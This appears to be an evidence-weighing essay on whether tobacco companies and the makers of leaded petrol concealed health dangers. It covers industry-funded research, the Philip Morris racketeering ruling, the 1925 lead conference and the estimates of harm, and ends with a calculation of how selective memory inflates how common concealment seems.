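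Health campaigners could have paid for sympathetic research too, but the European Environment Agency points out that sponsoring, publishing and criticising studies is expensive, so companies are likely to do more of it. *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda* describes an earlier case, a research foundation that the American sugar industry set up in 1943 to support its position, 11 years before the tobacco committee. In 1954 the tobacco committee hired the foundation's first scientific director, Robert Hockett. He could have taught the committee the sugar industry's methods, though his move alone doesn't prove that he did. This history still counts against the idea that tobacco companies invented the whole "playbook" and other industries copied them.

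### Who concluded that passive smoking was harmless?

From the 1970s the companies applied similar methods to research on how smoke affects people nearby, known as passive smoking. *Why review articles on the health effects of passive smoking reach different conclusions* (1998), by Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero, examined 106 review articles published between 1980 and 1995. Assessors graded the articles' quality and conclusions, and Barnes and Bero checked whether the reviewers had ties to the tobacco industry.

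| Authors of the review | Concluded that passive smoking was not harmful | Did not conclude this |
|---|---|---|
| With industry ties (31 reviews) | 29 | 2 |
| Without industry ties (75 reviews) | 10 | 65 |

The odds that a review by authors with industry ties would find no harm were 29 to 2, compared with 10 to 65 for other reviews. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of about 94. Barnes and Bero then adjusted for each article's quality, topic, year and whether it was peer-reviewed. The ratio was still 88.4, and none of the other factors predicted the conclusion.

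The true ratio could be much smaller or larger, because only two reviews fell into one of the four groups. Barnes and Bero's 95% confidence interval runs from 16.4 to 476.5, and even the lower end is a large difference. They could not tell from these figures how the difference arose. The industry may have changed some scientists' minds by paying them, or it may have looked for scientists who already doubted the danger and paid them to publish more. Either way, readers of the medical literature would have found the same lopsided set of reviews.

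Passive smoking also left more room for honest doubt than smoking itself, which may explain some of the ten sceptical reviews by authors without ties. In 1999 the epidemiologist John Bailar wrote that scientists still did not know whether passive smoking increased the risk of coronary heart disease. *Defending legitimate epidemiologic research*, a protest by a researcher whom the government criticised in its lawsuit, quotes him. A more recent review, *Health effects associated with exposure to secondhand smoke*, found very inconsistent results across studies but reaffirmed that passive smoking is harmful.

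Honest doubt doesn't explain the Tobacco Institute's response to a 1981 study that linked passive smoking to lung cancer. In advertisements and press releases, the institute said the study contained a statistical error. Kessler found that industry consultants had told the institute and two of the companies that the study was correct and that the institute knew there was no such error.

### What the court found in *United States v. Philip Morris*

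In 1999, the American government sued nine cigarette makers and two of their joint organisations under the Racketeer Influenced and Corrupt Organizations Act (RICO), which Congress passed in 1970 mainly to fight organised crime. The government had to show that the companies had acted together as an "enterprise" and that each had committed at least two acts of fraud by post or wire as part of a common scheme.

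This was a civil case, so no company could be convicted of a crime, despite the Los Angeles Times headline *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy*. Judge Kessler decided it without a jury, according to the Department of Justice's history of the case. She heard 84 witnesses in person, read testimony from another 162 and admitted almost 14,000 exhibits. Unlike the jury in the National City Lines case, she had to give reasons for her decision. Her ruling contained over 4,000 findings of fact, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's later *United States v. Philip Morris USA Inc* (2016).

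In August 2006 Kessler ruled that the companies had schemed to defraud smokers and potential smokers. She found that they had

- falsely denied that smoking damages health
- falsely denied that nicotine is addictive
- falsely denied that they designed cigarettes to deliver enough nicotine to keep people addicted
- falsely presented "light" and low-tar cigarettes as less harmful
- falsely denied that they marketed cigarettes to young people
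- falsely denied that passive smoking causes disease
- suppressed documents and research to keep the public from learning the truth and to protect themselves in court.

Kessler found that the government had not proved one important accusation, that the companies could have made less dangerous cigarettes and deliberately chose not to. The best-documented tobacco trial therefore doesn't support the claim, sometimes added to the tobacco story, that the companies had a safer cigarette and kept it off the market. People make a similar claim about General Motors and ethanol.

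The companies appealed, and in May 2009 the D.C. Circuit upheld nearly all of the decision against the manufacturers. It removed the two joint organisations from the case because they had dissolved, and sent four points about the remedies back to Kessler. The three judges checked Kessler's findings of fact only for clear mistakes. They did not decide the companies' challenge on youth marketing, because none of Kessler's remedies depended on it.

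On appeal, the companies argued that they could not have lied about passive smoking before 1986, when scientists reached a consensus. The judges replied that a company commits fraud if it says something it knows to be false, whatever others believe at the time. The companies also argued that the public already knew smoking was dangerous and so would not have believed them. The judges held that this made no difference, because the government did not have to prove that anyone had bought a cigarette because of the lies. The ruling is therefore strong evidence of what the companies knew and intended, but it doesn't show how much the lies increased smoking.

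The remedies were modest compared with the findings. An appeals court had already barred the government from claiming the companies' past profits. Kessler ordered the companies to publish corrective statements and to stop using words such as "light" and "mild", but refused to make them pay for a national programme to help smokers quit.

### How the files became public

For forty years after the first American smoker sued in 1954, the companies could boast that they had never lost a case, according to *Fighting Tobacco Smoking*. They had also kept most of their papers private. Then Merrell Williams, who worked for a law firm representing Brown & Williamson, stole copies of the company's documents. Someone using the name "Mr. Butts" sent them to Stanton Glantz, a tobacco researcher in San Francisco, according to PBS's *Addison Yeaman Memo*. In July 1995 the *Journal of the American Medical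 Association* published a series of papers about the documents, including *Looking through a keyhole at the tobacco industry*.

The leak covered only one company and its British parent. A lawsuit Minnesota filed in 1994 made millions of pages from the other companies public, and a 1998 settlement with 46 states kept them public. In 2006 Kessler ordered the companies to keep publishing documents from American smoking lawsuits for 15 more years, according to Tobacco Control Laws' *United States v. Philip Morris USA, Inc., et al* (2006).

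Most other industries' correspondence from the same years is still private, so the number of incriminating memos alone can't show that the tobacco companies behaved worse than companies in other industries.

### Which facts were secret?

The link between smoking and lung cancer was public from 1950, when researchers published it in leading journals, and newspapers and magazines soon reported it. The companies responded mainly by manufacturing doubt. They concealed one fact about cancer, that their own scientists agreed with the critics. A smoker in 1960 who heard the industry dispute the evidence had no way of knowing this, and might reasonably have assumed that people who studied cigarettes for a living had good reasons for their doubts.

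The charge of concealment fits nicotine much better. In July 1963 Addison Yeaman, Brown & Williamson's chief lawyer, wrote in a confidential memo that the company was "in the business of selling nicotine, an addictive drug". *Nicotine and addiction. The Brown and Williamson documents* (1995) traces what staff of the company and its British parent researched and said about nicotine from 1962 to 1984. In 1963 the companies considered giving some of their nicotine research to the Surgeon General's committee, but did not. Six months after Yeaman's memo, the committee described smoking as a habit, not an addiction, and no Surgeon General formally called nicotine addictive until 1988.

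Philip Morris also had its own evidence. In the early 1980s its researcher Victor DeNoble found that rats would press a lever to give themselves nicotine. The company stopped him from publishing the work and closed his laboratory in 1984. Ten years later, a Tobacco Institute official compared smokers on television to people who call themselves news junkies or chocoholics.

The companies replied in court that scientists had changed the meaning of "addiction" and that they had merely kept to an older one. This defense has some merit, since the 1964 committee used a narrow definition. But it doesn't explain why the companies also denied that nicotine caused "dependence", or why they compared giving up cigarettes to giving up candy. Kessler concluded that the companies wanted people to think quitting was no harder than dropping an everyday habit, and the appeal judges agreed that the evidence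 supported her.

The clearest case of concealment involves "light" cigarettes. Testing machines, which smoke every cigarette the same way, record less tar from light ones. But people who need a certain amount of nicotine compensate, mostly without noticing, by taking deeper or more frequent puffs, covering the ventilation holes in the filter or smoking more, so they inhale more tar than the machines measured. By the late 1960s and early 1970s, the companies knew from their own research that this made any health benefit unlikely. Evidence at the trial suggested that for some time they understood the effect better than regulators and public health researchers did.

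They nevertheless sold light cigarettes to people who were worried about their health or thinking of quitting. These customers faced a specific decision, and the companies had the facts needed to make it. Dario Amodei's remark that cigarette companies knew of dangers and didn't talk about them is most accurate about light cigarettes and nicotine, and least accurate about lung cancer.

### Did everybody already know?

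How much the public knew became a central question in the lawsuits. The companies' lawyers could argue that smokers who understood the risk had chosen to take it. They also argued that doctors and scientists had honestly disagreed for many years, so the companies had been entitled to say that nobody had proved the link. The Stanford historian Robert Proctor combined the two defences in the title of a 2006 paper, *Everyone knew but no one had proof*.

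The defences are logically compatible, because people often believe things before scientists prove them. But they are in tension, because if everybody knew that cigarettes caused cancer, the companies spent decades and a great deal of money denying something nobody doubted.

Lawyers for both the tobacco companies and smokers can cite polls from the time. In 1954 Gallup found that about 90% of Americans had heard or read that smoking might cause lung cancer, which supports the companies' argument that "everyone knew". But only 41% said they thought smoking was one of the causes. The share who thought so had reached about 50% by 1960 and 71% by 1969, five years after the Surgeon General's report.

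A campaign of doubt could work by keeping people who had heard that smoking caused lung cancer from believing it. Some smokers would have doubted it anyway, because they had a good reason to hope it was wrong. Even a smoker who agreed that smoking was "one of the causes" might not understand the size of the risk, and could still think of lung cancer as a rare misfortune.

The companies paid historians to testify about what the public had known. In *Should Historians Be Working for the Tobacco Industry?*, an essay first published in *The Lancet* and republished by History News Network, Proctor identifies at least 29 who had done so by 2004 and only two, including himself, who had testified against the companies. He argues that the defence historians mostly lacked expertise in the subject and sometimes made mistakes. Kenneth Ludmerer, a historian of medical education, wrote in 2002 that there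 had been no credible evidence linking smoking to lung cancer before 1950. Proctor, who has written a book about Nazi cancer research, points to earlier German studies.

His more important criticism is that the industry's historians were selective in what they studied. They collected old newspaper warnings, slang and popular songs about the dangers of smoking, but did not study what the companies were saying at the same time. When lawyers asked about the industry's denials, the historians could truthfully answer that they had not researched them. He says they generally did not falsify or fabricate anything. The industry's lawyers were selective too. In the 1980s they dropped a consultant, Robert Sobel, who had published a history of the cigarette, because some of his findings conflicted with their case.

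Ludmerer testified that a law firm had drafted his report to save him time and that it reflected his views. He earned over half a million dollars from such work, and he thought it would be an "aberration" for funding to influence a scholar's independence. Barnes and Bero's figures make that hard to accept as a general rule. But the newspaper warnings existed regardless of his fee, and Proctor accepts that many people knew cigarettes were harmful. He asks whether twelve-year-olds who were just starting to smoke knew this, and whether they had heard of emphysema. These are better questions than whether "the public" knew, because most smokers start young and the companies' lawyers were asking juries to hold smokers to that decision for life.

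### How much did the campaign change smoking?

American cigarette consumption fell from about 3,890 per adult in 1952 to 3,550 in 1954, a drop of 9%. After the Frank Statement it rose again, to a peak of about 4,350 in 1963. These figures can't show how much of the recovery, if any, came from the industry's propaganda, because other causes could also explain it. Filter cigarettes went from almost nothing to about half of the market during the 1950s, and many smokers thought they solved the health problem. The companies also kept up their ordinary advertising, and Americans grew richer.

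One way to estimate the campaign's effect is to look at people it was less likely to persuade, such as American doctors, who read the medical journals themselves. *The historical decline of tobacco smoking among United States physicians* (Smith, 2008) found that many doctors had begun to question the safety of tobacco by the 1950s. Surveys of doctors in Massachusetts suggest that the share who smoked cigarettes regularly fell by at least a fifth, from about half in 1954 to under 40% in 1959, while smoking in the country as a whole was increasing. Other Americans might have quit sooner if they had trusted the evidence as much as doctors did.

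The industry was not responsible for the whole difference. Doctors saw patients die of lung cancer, understood statistics better than most people and had colleagues who were quitting. But the industry's research committee sent its literature to doctors too, so they were not free of its influence. The comparison makes it plausible that the industry had a sizeable effect, but it doesn't show how large the effect was.

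From 1967, American broadcasters that carried cigarette advertisements also had to give time to messages against smoking. Consumption per adult fell by about 7% between 1967 and 1970. In January 1971 a ban took cigarette advertisements off the air, most of the opposing messages went with them, and consumption rose slightly over the next two years. Taxes and other events also affected sales, but the episode suggests that publicity about the danger could reduce smoking. If so, publicity that cast doubt on the danger could probably increase it.

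Some limits on the effect are clearer. About four in five Japanese men smoked in the mid-1960s, when a state monopoly sold the country's cigarettes, so a society could smoke heavily without an American public relations campaign. Many American smokers also failed to quit after they accepted the evidence. Research that reached Philip Morris's managers in 1985 found that most smokers wished they did not smoke. Better information would have helped these people less than it would have helped those who had not yet started, for whom the industry's silence about nicotine mattered most.

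The evidence that the companies affected courts and regulators is stronger. They lost no smoker's lawsuit for four decades, and Panzer credited the strategy for the industry's record in court. Landman and Glantz (2009) report that Philip Morris used what it called a "sand in the gears" strategy against the Environmental Protection Agency's assessment of passive smoking, and that political and administrative tactics delayed the assessment by two and a half years, until December 1992. Glantz was not a neutral observer, since the industry had attacked his research, but the delay is easier to date and trace than a change in millions of people's habits.

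### Verdict on each claim

| Component claim | The popular version | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Act | The companies hid the danger and paid for doubt | True for doubt. On concealment, true for nicotine, "light" cigarettes and their own scientists' beliefs, but false for the basic link with lung cancer |
| Knowledge | They knew from the start that cigarettes killed people | True of many company scientists by the late 1950s and of senior executives later. Unproven for the presidents who met in December 1953 |
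| Intent | They meant to deceive smokers | True. Kessler found intent to defraud and the appeal judges upheld her, though some individuals may have believed what they said |
| Effect | Smoking killed millions, and the campaign kept people smoking | Certain for smoking. Probable for the campaign, but nobody knows how many people it affected; its effect on lawsuits and regulation is better documented |
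| Counterfactual | If the companies had told the truth, people would have stopped smoking in the 1950s | Unlikely for most smokers, because of addiction. More would probably have quit, and fewer would have started or switched to "light" cigarettes instead of quitting |

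## Was the danger of leaded petrol hidden from the public?

Leaded petrol was front-page news in New York as early as October 1924, which casts doubt on the popular story that General Motors (GM) and its partners were as secretive as the cigarette makers. The same story says they also passed over a safer additive.

### A penny's worth of lead

In a petrol engine, a piston compresses a mixture of fuel and air, a spark lights it, and the hot gas pushes the piston back down. Compressing the mixture more gets more work out of each gallon. But at high compression, the ordinary petrol of the 1920s burned too abruptly. This problem, called "knock" after the noise it made, wasted power and could damage the engine. Charles Kettering, GM's head of research, explained the problem at a government conference in May 1925. The U.S. Public Health Service's *Proceedings of a Conference* (1925) records his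 estimate that cars used only about 5% of the energy in their petrol.

Thomas Midgley, who worked for Kettering in Dayton, Ohio, discovered in December 1921 that tetraethyl lead, an oily liquid, stops knock. It breaks down in the heat of the cylinder, releasing lead that interferes with the reactions that make fuel explode early. Kovarik (2005) reports in *ETHYL* that two to four grams were enough to treat a gallon of petrol and cost about a penny. In 1923 Midgley calculated that the additive, at three cents a gallon, could capture a fifth of the petrol market and bring in about $36 million a year.

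GM also wanted to sell faster and more powerful cars than Ford. DuPont, which owned 38% of GM, manufactured the lead additive, and Standard Oil of New Jersey had petrol to put it in. In 1924 GM and Standard Oil set up the Ethyl Gasoline Corporation to market the product as "Ethyl". Rosner and Markowitz's *A 'Gift of God'?* reproduces a 1927 advertisement for it that does not mention lead.

### Warnings before the first sale

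In October 1922, four months before leaded petrol went on sale, the chemist William Mansfield Clark warned the Public Health Service of "a serious menace to the public health". He predicted that lead dust would hang low over busy streets. An official at the Service proposed experiments, but the director of the division that would have run them objected that they might take a year and that ordinary use would show whether there was a risk.

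The Surgeon General asked DuPont's chairman about the danger, and Midgley replied that the companies had considered the question seriously, although "no actual experimental data has been taken". He still expected the average street to have too little lead to detect.

GM then paid the federal Bureau of Mines to test exhaust fumes on animals. The Bureau agreed not to issue press reports during the work, and its staff avoided the word "lead" even in internal letters, in case one leaked. By August 1924 the contract required the Bureau to submit its papers to Ethyl for "comment, criticism, and approval", which gave the company power to suppress a bad result. In July a GM researcher had told the American Medical Association that the study would find no danger.

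### Bayway

Late in October 1924, workers at Standard Oil's Bayway refinery in New Jersey began to hallucinate and turn violent. Within days, five of the 49 workers in the tetraethyl lead plant were dead and another 35 were seriously ill. A supervisor told reporters that the men "probably went insane because they worked too hard".

Midgley washed his hands in tetraethyl lead in front of reporters and said he would happily do so every day. He didn't mention that he had taken a long holiday in Florida the year before to recover from lead poisoning. He blamed the injuries on workers who ignored instructions, but the local prosecutor thought many of the men had not known the danger.

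The publicity revealed earlier deaths at GM's site in Dayton and DuPont's plant at Deepwater, New Jersey. The companies had largely kept these deaths out of the news. A local editor told the New York Times that DuPont would "suppress things about the lead plant at Deepwater". The Times counted more than 300 poisonings there in two years. Kovarik's *The Ethyl conflict & the media* puts the number of deaths across all the plants at 17 or more.

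New York City, Philadelphia, New Jersey and other places banned leaded petrol, and New York City's ban lasted more than three years. The day after the fifth Bayway victim died, the Bureau of Mines released its preliminary findings, and the Times headline read "No Peril to Public Seen in Ethyl Gas". Alice Hamilton of Harvard and others criticised the Bureau's animal tests, partly because it had kept the cages well ventilated and let no lead dust build up.

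The companies had one good argument, which was that the deaths at Bayway didn't show that leaded petrol would harm the public. The men who died had handled concentrated tetraethyl lead, which passes through the skin and attacks the brain, while drivers would handle a very dilute mixture and breathe lead dust from exhausts. The deaths proved that making the additive was deadly, but anyone who feared for the public had to argue from the long record of lead poisoning among painters, printers and smelters.

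### The conference of May 1925

Ethyl suspended sales on 5 May 1925, after distributing about 300 million gallons. Two weeks later, more than 100 people attended the Surgeon General's conference. The Surgeon General, Hugh Cumming, told them that no federal law would let his service control tetraethyl lead even if they found it harmful. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, pointed out that the government would have had full authority if petrol were a food.

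Henderson had set out his fears in an April speech, which the Times reported. *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century* quotes his prediction that conditions would "grow worse so gradually" that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public noticed. Hamilton told the conference that nobody could control conditions across the whole country the way a factory could control its own. Frank Howard, speaking for Ethyl, called the additive an "apparent gift of God" that would make the nation's oil last longer, at a time when many people expected American oil to run out within decades.

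Most of the health officials present did not want a ban. Henry Vaughan, president of the American Public Health Association, said city health statistics contained nothing to justify one. Emery Hayhurst of the Ohio health department argued that 27 months of sales would have revealed any poisonings. The public did not know that Hayhurst was a paid consultant to Ethyl. He had also written an unsigned editorial in the association's journal that reported "complete safety". Vaughan's opinion is therefore better evidence than Hayhurst's of what independent officials thought.

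### What 252 men could reveal

The conference asked for a committee of seven experts, a study at public expense, and an answer by January if possible. The U.S. Public Health Service's *The Use of Tetraethyl Lead Gasoline in Its Relation to Public Health* (1926) describes the study, in which doctors examined five groups of men in Ohio, where leaded petrol had been on sale longest.

| Group | Men | Exposure |
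|---|---|---|
| A | 36 | Drove Dayton's municipal cars, which used ordinary petrol |
| B | 77 | Drove a Dayton utility company's cars, which used leaded petrol |
| C | 21 | Worked in garages or handled petrol, all of it ordinary |
| D | 57 | Did similar work with leaded petrol |
| E | 61 | Worked in factories with a known lead hazard |

The doctors measured lead in the men's faeces, tested the strength of their wrists and fingers, and looked for stippling, the dark specks that lead can cause in red blood cells. Group E was a sensible check on these tests, which would have been useless if they had found nothing in those men. The doctors found some stippling and a little stored lead among men exposed to leaded petrol, but no clear case of poisoning.

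The study could have detected a fast-acting poison but had little chance of detecting a slow one, because the utility company had only used leaded petrol since July 1923. All the men were adults who were well enough to work, so the study missed children and anyone who had fallen ill and quit. The drivers in groups A and B used the same city's streets, so comparing them could show the effect of a man's own fuel, but not of the exhaust that everyone breathed, which was Henderson's main worry.

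Groups B and D were also small, with 134 men between them. If leaded petrol caused an obvious illness in one man in 200, the chance that the study would have found no cases among them is 0.995 to the power of 134, or about 51%. The same rate across a country of more than 100 million people would mean more than 500,000 cases.

To estimate exposure in the street, the committee relied partly on Ethyl's laboratory, which had found only 30% of the petrol's lead in the exhaust and assumed that the rest stayed in the engine. One member used this result to make a "very tentative" estimate of 0.02 micrograms of lead per cubic metre of air. City air in the 1960s contained more than 1 microgram per cubic metre, at least fifty times as much, although traffic had grown enormously by then.

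In January 1926 the committee found "no good grounds for prohibiting" leaded petrol, provided there were proper regulations. Its members, Howell, Chesley and colleagues (1926), wrote that longer experience might reveal chronic disease even from the slight storage of lead they had seen, and that the investigation "must not be allowed to lapse". They wanted Congress to pay for further investigation. The government never followed this advice, and sales resumed that year.

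### Safe until someone proves otherwise

Robert Kehoe, a young doctor whom GM had hired in 1924, promised the conference that the companies would stop distributing leaded petrol "from that moment" if anyone could show an "actual hazard" to the public. But he said they would not abandon something so useful on the basis of opinion. Nriagu (1998), in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of "Show Me the Data"*, draws on the historian Alan Loeb, who called this the Kehoe rule. In practice, the rule treated lead as safe until critics proved it harmful.

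The rule left the public breathing a slow poison for the decades its effects took to appear, even though it sounds like ordinary scientific caution. The critics also lacked the money to find the proof. When the committee asked for further public research, Kehoe recommended that the industry pay for it instead, and the Public Health Service agreed.

Kehoe became Ethyl's medical director and ran the Kettering Laboratory at the University of Cincinnati. The lead industry built the laboratory and paid his salary, except for the one dollar a year that came from the university. In 1966 he told a Senate committee that makers and distributors of lead additives had financed most of the research on lead in the general population.

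Kehoe used the laboratory to develop a theory that lead is a natural part of the human body, that the body gets rid of it about as fast as it takes it in, and that adults are not harmed by levels below 80 micrograms per decilitre of blood. He had evidence for parts of this. Volunteers ate or breathed measured doses of lead for months, sometimes years, and his team could point to lead in the streets of Columbus, Ohio, where nobody had sold leaded petrol. But people without leaded petrol still had lead pipes and lead paint, so Kehoe was treating typical levels of lead as natural ones.

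Other researchers sometimes faced direct pressure. In 1943 Randolph Byers reported behaviour problems in 20 children who had suffered lead poisoning. According to Kovarik, industry representatives offered him research money, then threatened to sue when he refused it.

### Patterson and Needleman

Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology, challenged Kehoe. To work out the age of the Earth, Patterson needed to measure tiny amounts of lead in meteorites, but lead from the air, his clothes and his own hair kept ruining his samples. He built an exceptionally clean laboratory, which let him estimate how much lead the environment had contained before industry. In 1965 he calculated that Americans had about 100 times the natural amount of lead in their blood.

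Kehoe reviewed Patterson's paper for the journal. He called Patterson "woefully ignorant" but recommended publishing the paper so that other scientists could demolish its conclusions. This suggests that Kehoe believed his own theory, since someone who knew it was false would be unlikely to help a critic publish. Patterson then lost research funding, and members of his institute's board who worked for oil companies pressed his dean to dismiss him. Ice cores and ocean sediments later confirmed his main finding.

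Patterson had shown that people carried far more lead than their ancestors, but not that it was making them ill. Herbert Needleman, a psychiatrist, supplied much of the evidence of harm by collecting children's milk teeth, which preserve a record of exposure long after the lead has left the blood. In 1979 he reported that, among children with no obvious symptoms of poisoning, those with a lot of lead in their teeth scored about four points lower on IQ tests than those with little, after he allowed for differences such as social class. A scientist who worked with the lead industry accused him of manipulating his data, and a law firm representing Ethyl prompted a federal inquiry in 1991, but both attempts to discredit him failed.

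### How lead left petrol

The United States had begun phasing down leaded petrol before Needleman's 1979 study, and health was only one reason. The Clean Air Act of 1970 required deep cuts in other exhaust pollutants, which carmakers achieved with catalytic converters. Lead ruins these converters, so GM, which had sold its share of Ethyl in 1962, now needed unleaded petrol.

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed a separate limit on health grounds in 1972. Bridbord and Hanson (2009), in *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation*, recall how hard it was to find scientists who would support it in public, as one would expect after the industry had paid for most of the research for forty years. The final rule, in 1973, scheduled a cut in lead from about two grams a gallon to half a gram by 1979.

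Ethyl sued, and in 1974 a three-judge panel of the federal appeals court in Washington threw out the EPA's rule as "arbitrary and capricious". The full court reversed that decision in March 1976 in *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA*, holding that the law was precautionary and that the agency did not have to prove actual harm before it acted. This was the opposite of Kehoe's rule. Ethyl could still say it had not broken Kehoe's promise, since in its view nobody had yet shown an "actual hazard". As with Scott Alexander's imaginary Exxon statement, the company could always decide that the time to act had not come.

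The EPA cut the limit to a tenth of a gram in 1986, and leaded fuel for road vehicles was banned in 1996. The average blood lead level of American children under six fell from 16.5 micrograms per decilitre in the mid-1970s to 3.6 by 1996. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for road vehicles, stopped in July 2021, though some small aircraft still use leaded fuel.

### Was ethanol a real alternative?

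In *The Secret History of Lead* (Type Investigations, 2000), the journalist Jamie Kitman accuses the companies of putting "a known poison" into petrol for profit. He and Kovarik both argue that the companies could instead have used ethanol (ordinary alcohol), which also stops knock.

Midgley certainly misled people about the alternatives. In April 1925 he told the American Chemical Society that, as far as science knew, tetraethyl lead was "the only material available". Three years earlier he had published a paper that listed alcohol and benzene among known remedies for knock. He had also called alcohol "the fuel of the future" in a letter to Kettering. In September 1925 Howard wrote privately to Kettering that blends with benzol, a form of benzene, were "equal or superior" to Ethyl at preventing knock.

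Kovarik accuses Kettering of the same deceit, which is less fair. According to the conference record, Kettering said that alcohols and some other fuels allowed high compression without knock. He said the difficulty was the "great volume" of ordinary petrol. His claim about supply is disputable, but he didn't deny that alcohol worked.

It is also wrong to call alcohol fuel "suppressed", because *Scientific American* had been discussing it for years and drivers in about two dozen countries used it. GM's researchers had themselves hoped to switch to it. According to a 1936 DuPont history, "an important special motive" for developing tetraethyl lead was that high-compression engines would be easier to convert to alcohol when oil ran out. In *Charles F. Kettering and the 1921 discovery of tetraethyl lead*, Kovarik argues that Kettering lost a power struggle over this plan. New oil discoveries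 in the late 1920s removed the reason for the plan anyway.

Whether ethanol could have replaced lead across America is harder to settle. A blend needs 10% to 20% alcohol to match the effect of lead. Madabout Kitcars' *Tetra-ethyl lead*, a car enthusiasts' page, gives the usual dose of Ethyl's lead fluid as only one part in 1,260. Midgley's sales forecast implies a market of about six billion gallons a year, so even a 10% blend would have needed 600 million gallons of alcohol a year during Prohibition. Alcohol blends also absorb water, which can separate out in the tank and rust the fuel line.

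Alcohol may not have been prohibitively expensive. In August 1925 Ford relayed a report that it cost 10 to 20 cents a gallon to make, roughly the price of petrol or less, and each gallon of alcohol would have replaced a gallon of petrol. But the figure was secondhand, and Ford was GM's main competitor. The governments of several countries that used alcohol blends also wanted to help farmers or import less oil.

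The argument against lead is stronger when it doesn't depend on ethanol. Companies were already selling benzol blends and petrol made from better crude, and new refining methods were being developed. Carmakers could also have accepted lower compression for a few more years. When countries gave up lead, they relied on a mixture of refining methods and additives, and a similar mixture could probably have worked in the 1930s at a somewhat higher cost.

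### What did Midgley know?

Midgley had been poisoned by lead himself and knew that tetraethyl lead was dangerous to handle. A confidential DuPont report later said that the compound's "extremely hazardous nature" was well known to all three companies before Bayway. The companies therefore have no excuse for the conditions in their plants, where men recovered molten lead with shovels and boots.

Several scientists had warned Midgley that leaded petrol could endanger the public, and he had no data with which to answer them. But nobody in 1925 had evidence that small amounts of lead lower children's intelligence. Howard recalled that Midgley used to point out how much lead was already in Dayton's drinking water, which suggests he had convinced himself that the petrol was safe. Sutton, in *Thomas Midgley and the toxic legacy of leaded fuel*, calls the companies' assurances an "error". That is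 too kind to Midgley, who told the public that his product was safe without having checked, but it is closer to the evidence than the claim that he knew he was poisoning everyone.

Some of the industry's scientists had private doubts. Frederick Flinn of Columbia University, who studied the additive for Ethyl, wrote to a government official nine days before the conference that he was "convinced that there is some hazard". He asked the official to keep his remarks confidential.

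### How large was the harm?

The best evidence concerns children's learning. In *How Much Would Reducing Lead Exposure Improve Children's Learning*, Crawfurd, Todd and colleagues combined many studies and corrected for journals' tendency to publish striking results. They estimate that learning falls by 0.12 standard deviations for each one-unit increase in the natural logarithm of blood lead. The American decline from 16.5 to 3.6 micrograms per decilitre is about 1.5 units, which implies a gain of 0.18 standard deviations, or 2.7 IQ points.

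That figure is rough, because none of the studies was an experiment and lead was also being removed from food cans and paint in those years. But it is close to a 2022 estimate by Michael McFarland and colleagues that childhood lead exposure had lowered the IQ of Americans alive in 2015 by an average of 2.6 points, or 824 million points in total. One person would hardly notice such a loss, though across a population it pushes many more children into the range where they need special help at school.

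Lead also harmed adults. Kitman cites a 1985 EPA study estimating that lead-related heart disease killed up to 5,000 Americans a year before the phase-down.

The claim that leaded petrol caused the crime wave of the late twentieth century is much weaker. In *The Lead-Crime Hypothesis*, Higney, Hanley and Moro (2022) pooled 542 estimates from 24 studies and found signs that studies showing no effect had often gone unpublished. After correcting for this, they estimate that a 10% fall in lead reduces crime by about 0.9%, and that cleaner air and petrol may explain 7% to 28% of the fall in American homicide. An earlier draft, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Does reducing lead exposure limit crime?* (2022), gave a range of 0% to 36%. It reported almost no effect in the best studies, so the answer depends heavily on which studies one trusts.

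The blog Jabberwocking objects that few studies might find that lead reduces crime because it really does increase crime, making the opposite result unlikely to arise by chance. This is a reasonable objection to one of the tests for bias, but Higney and colleagues used several. Lead probably increased crime somewhat, and most of the later decline in crime had other causes.

### An open debate with a bad ending

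The main danger, that lead from exhausts would slowly poison city dwellers, was public. Henderson described it in the country's leading newspaper a year before sales resumed. The companies did conceal some things: they kept quiet about deaths at Dayton and Deepwater, obtained a veto over a government study, used a health official who was secretly their consultant, and misrepresented the alternatives. But nothing in the company papers that Kovarik or Rosner and Markowitz quote resembles the cigarette makers' private research on nicotine.

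The public later forgot the controversy of the 1920s. Kovarik reports that none of the lawyers in the 1970s lawsuits knew about it. When Chicago banned leaded petrol in 1984, the New York Times called it the first ban of its kind, although the paper had reported New York's ban sixty years earlier.

Weak institutions explain more of the outcome than secrecy does. The Public Health Service had no power to stop sales and no money for research, its experts had only seven months, and it left the follow-up to the seller. This looks partly like regulatory capture, since Kehoe advised letting the industry pay, but most health officials had opposed a ban before he had much influence because they sincerely believed critics should have to prove harm. Yudkowsky and Soares cite the case as an example of an industry that carried on despite warnings, which is sound either way.

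| Component claim | The popular version | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Act | The companies sold leaded petrol and hid the danger | True that they sold it despite expert warnings. They hid workers' deaths and their influence over research, but the risk to the public was openly debated |
| Knowledge | They knew all along that they were poisoning the public | Unsupported for the 1920s. They knew lead was a poison, had heard the warnings and had not done the research. From 1965 they had Patterson's evidence and disputed it |
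| Intent | They chose lead over a safer additive for profit | Largely true. Profit was a main reason, and Midgley misled people about the alternatives, but saving oil was a real aim too |
| Effect | Leaded petrol damaged a generation and caused a crime wave | True for the damage, probably a few IQ points per child as well as heart disease. For crime, it was at most a partial cause |
| Counterfactual | Without the companies' deceit, drivers would have used ethanol | Unproven. Benzol, alcohol and better refining together could probably have replaced lead, but ethanol alone might not have |

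## Are the famous cases typical of how companies behave?

Leaded petrol, cigarettes and the streetcar became famous because something went wrong and people blamed a company. Even with accurate accounts of all three, we could not work out how often companies hide the harm they do without also knowing about less famous companies. A company that finds a hazard and quietly fixes it rarely becomes famous, and this selection effect can make concealment look more common than it is.

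### Working back from the remembered cases

We can work out the size of this selection effect if we know how likely people are to remember each kind of case. Suppose that 80% of remembered cases involve concealment, and that people remember a case with probability 0.9 if the company concealed the hazard and 0.05 if it did not.

Suppose 1,100 companies each discovered a hazard and 200 of them concealed it. If people remember 90% of the concealment cases (180) and 5% of the other 900 (45), then 180 of the 225 remembered cases, or 80%, involve concealment. The true rate is 200 out of 1,100, or about 18%.

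We can repeat the calculation for other numbers by using odds. A concealed case is 18 times as likely to be remembered as an open one (0.9 ÷ 0.05), so the odds of concealment among remembered cases are 18 times the true odds. A share of 80% means odds of 4 to 1. Dividing by 18 gives true odds of 4 to 18, a share of about 18%, as before.

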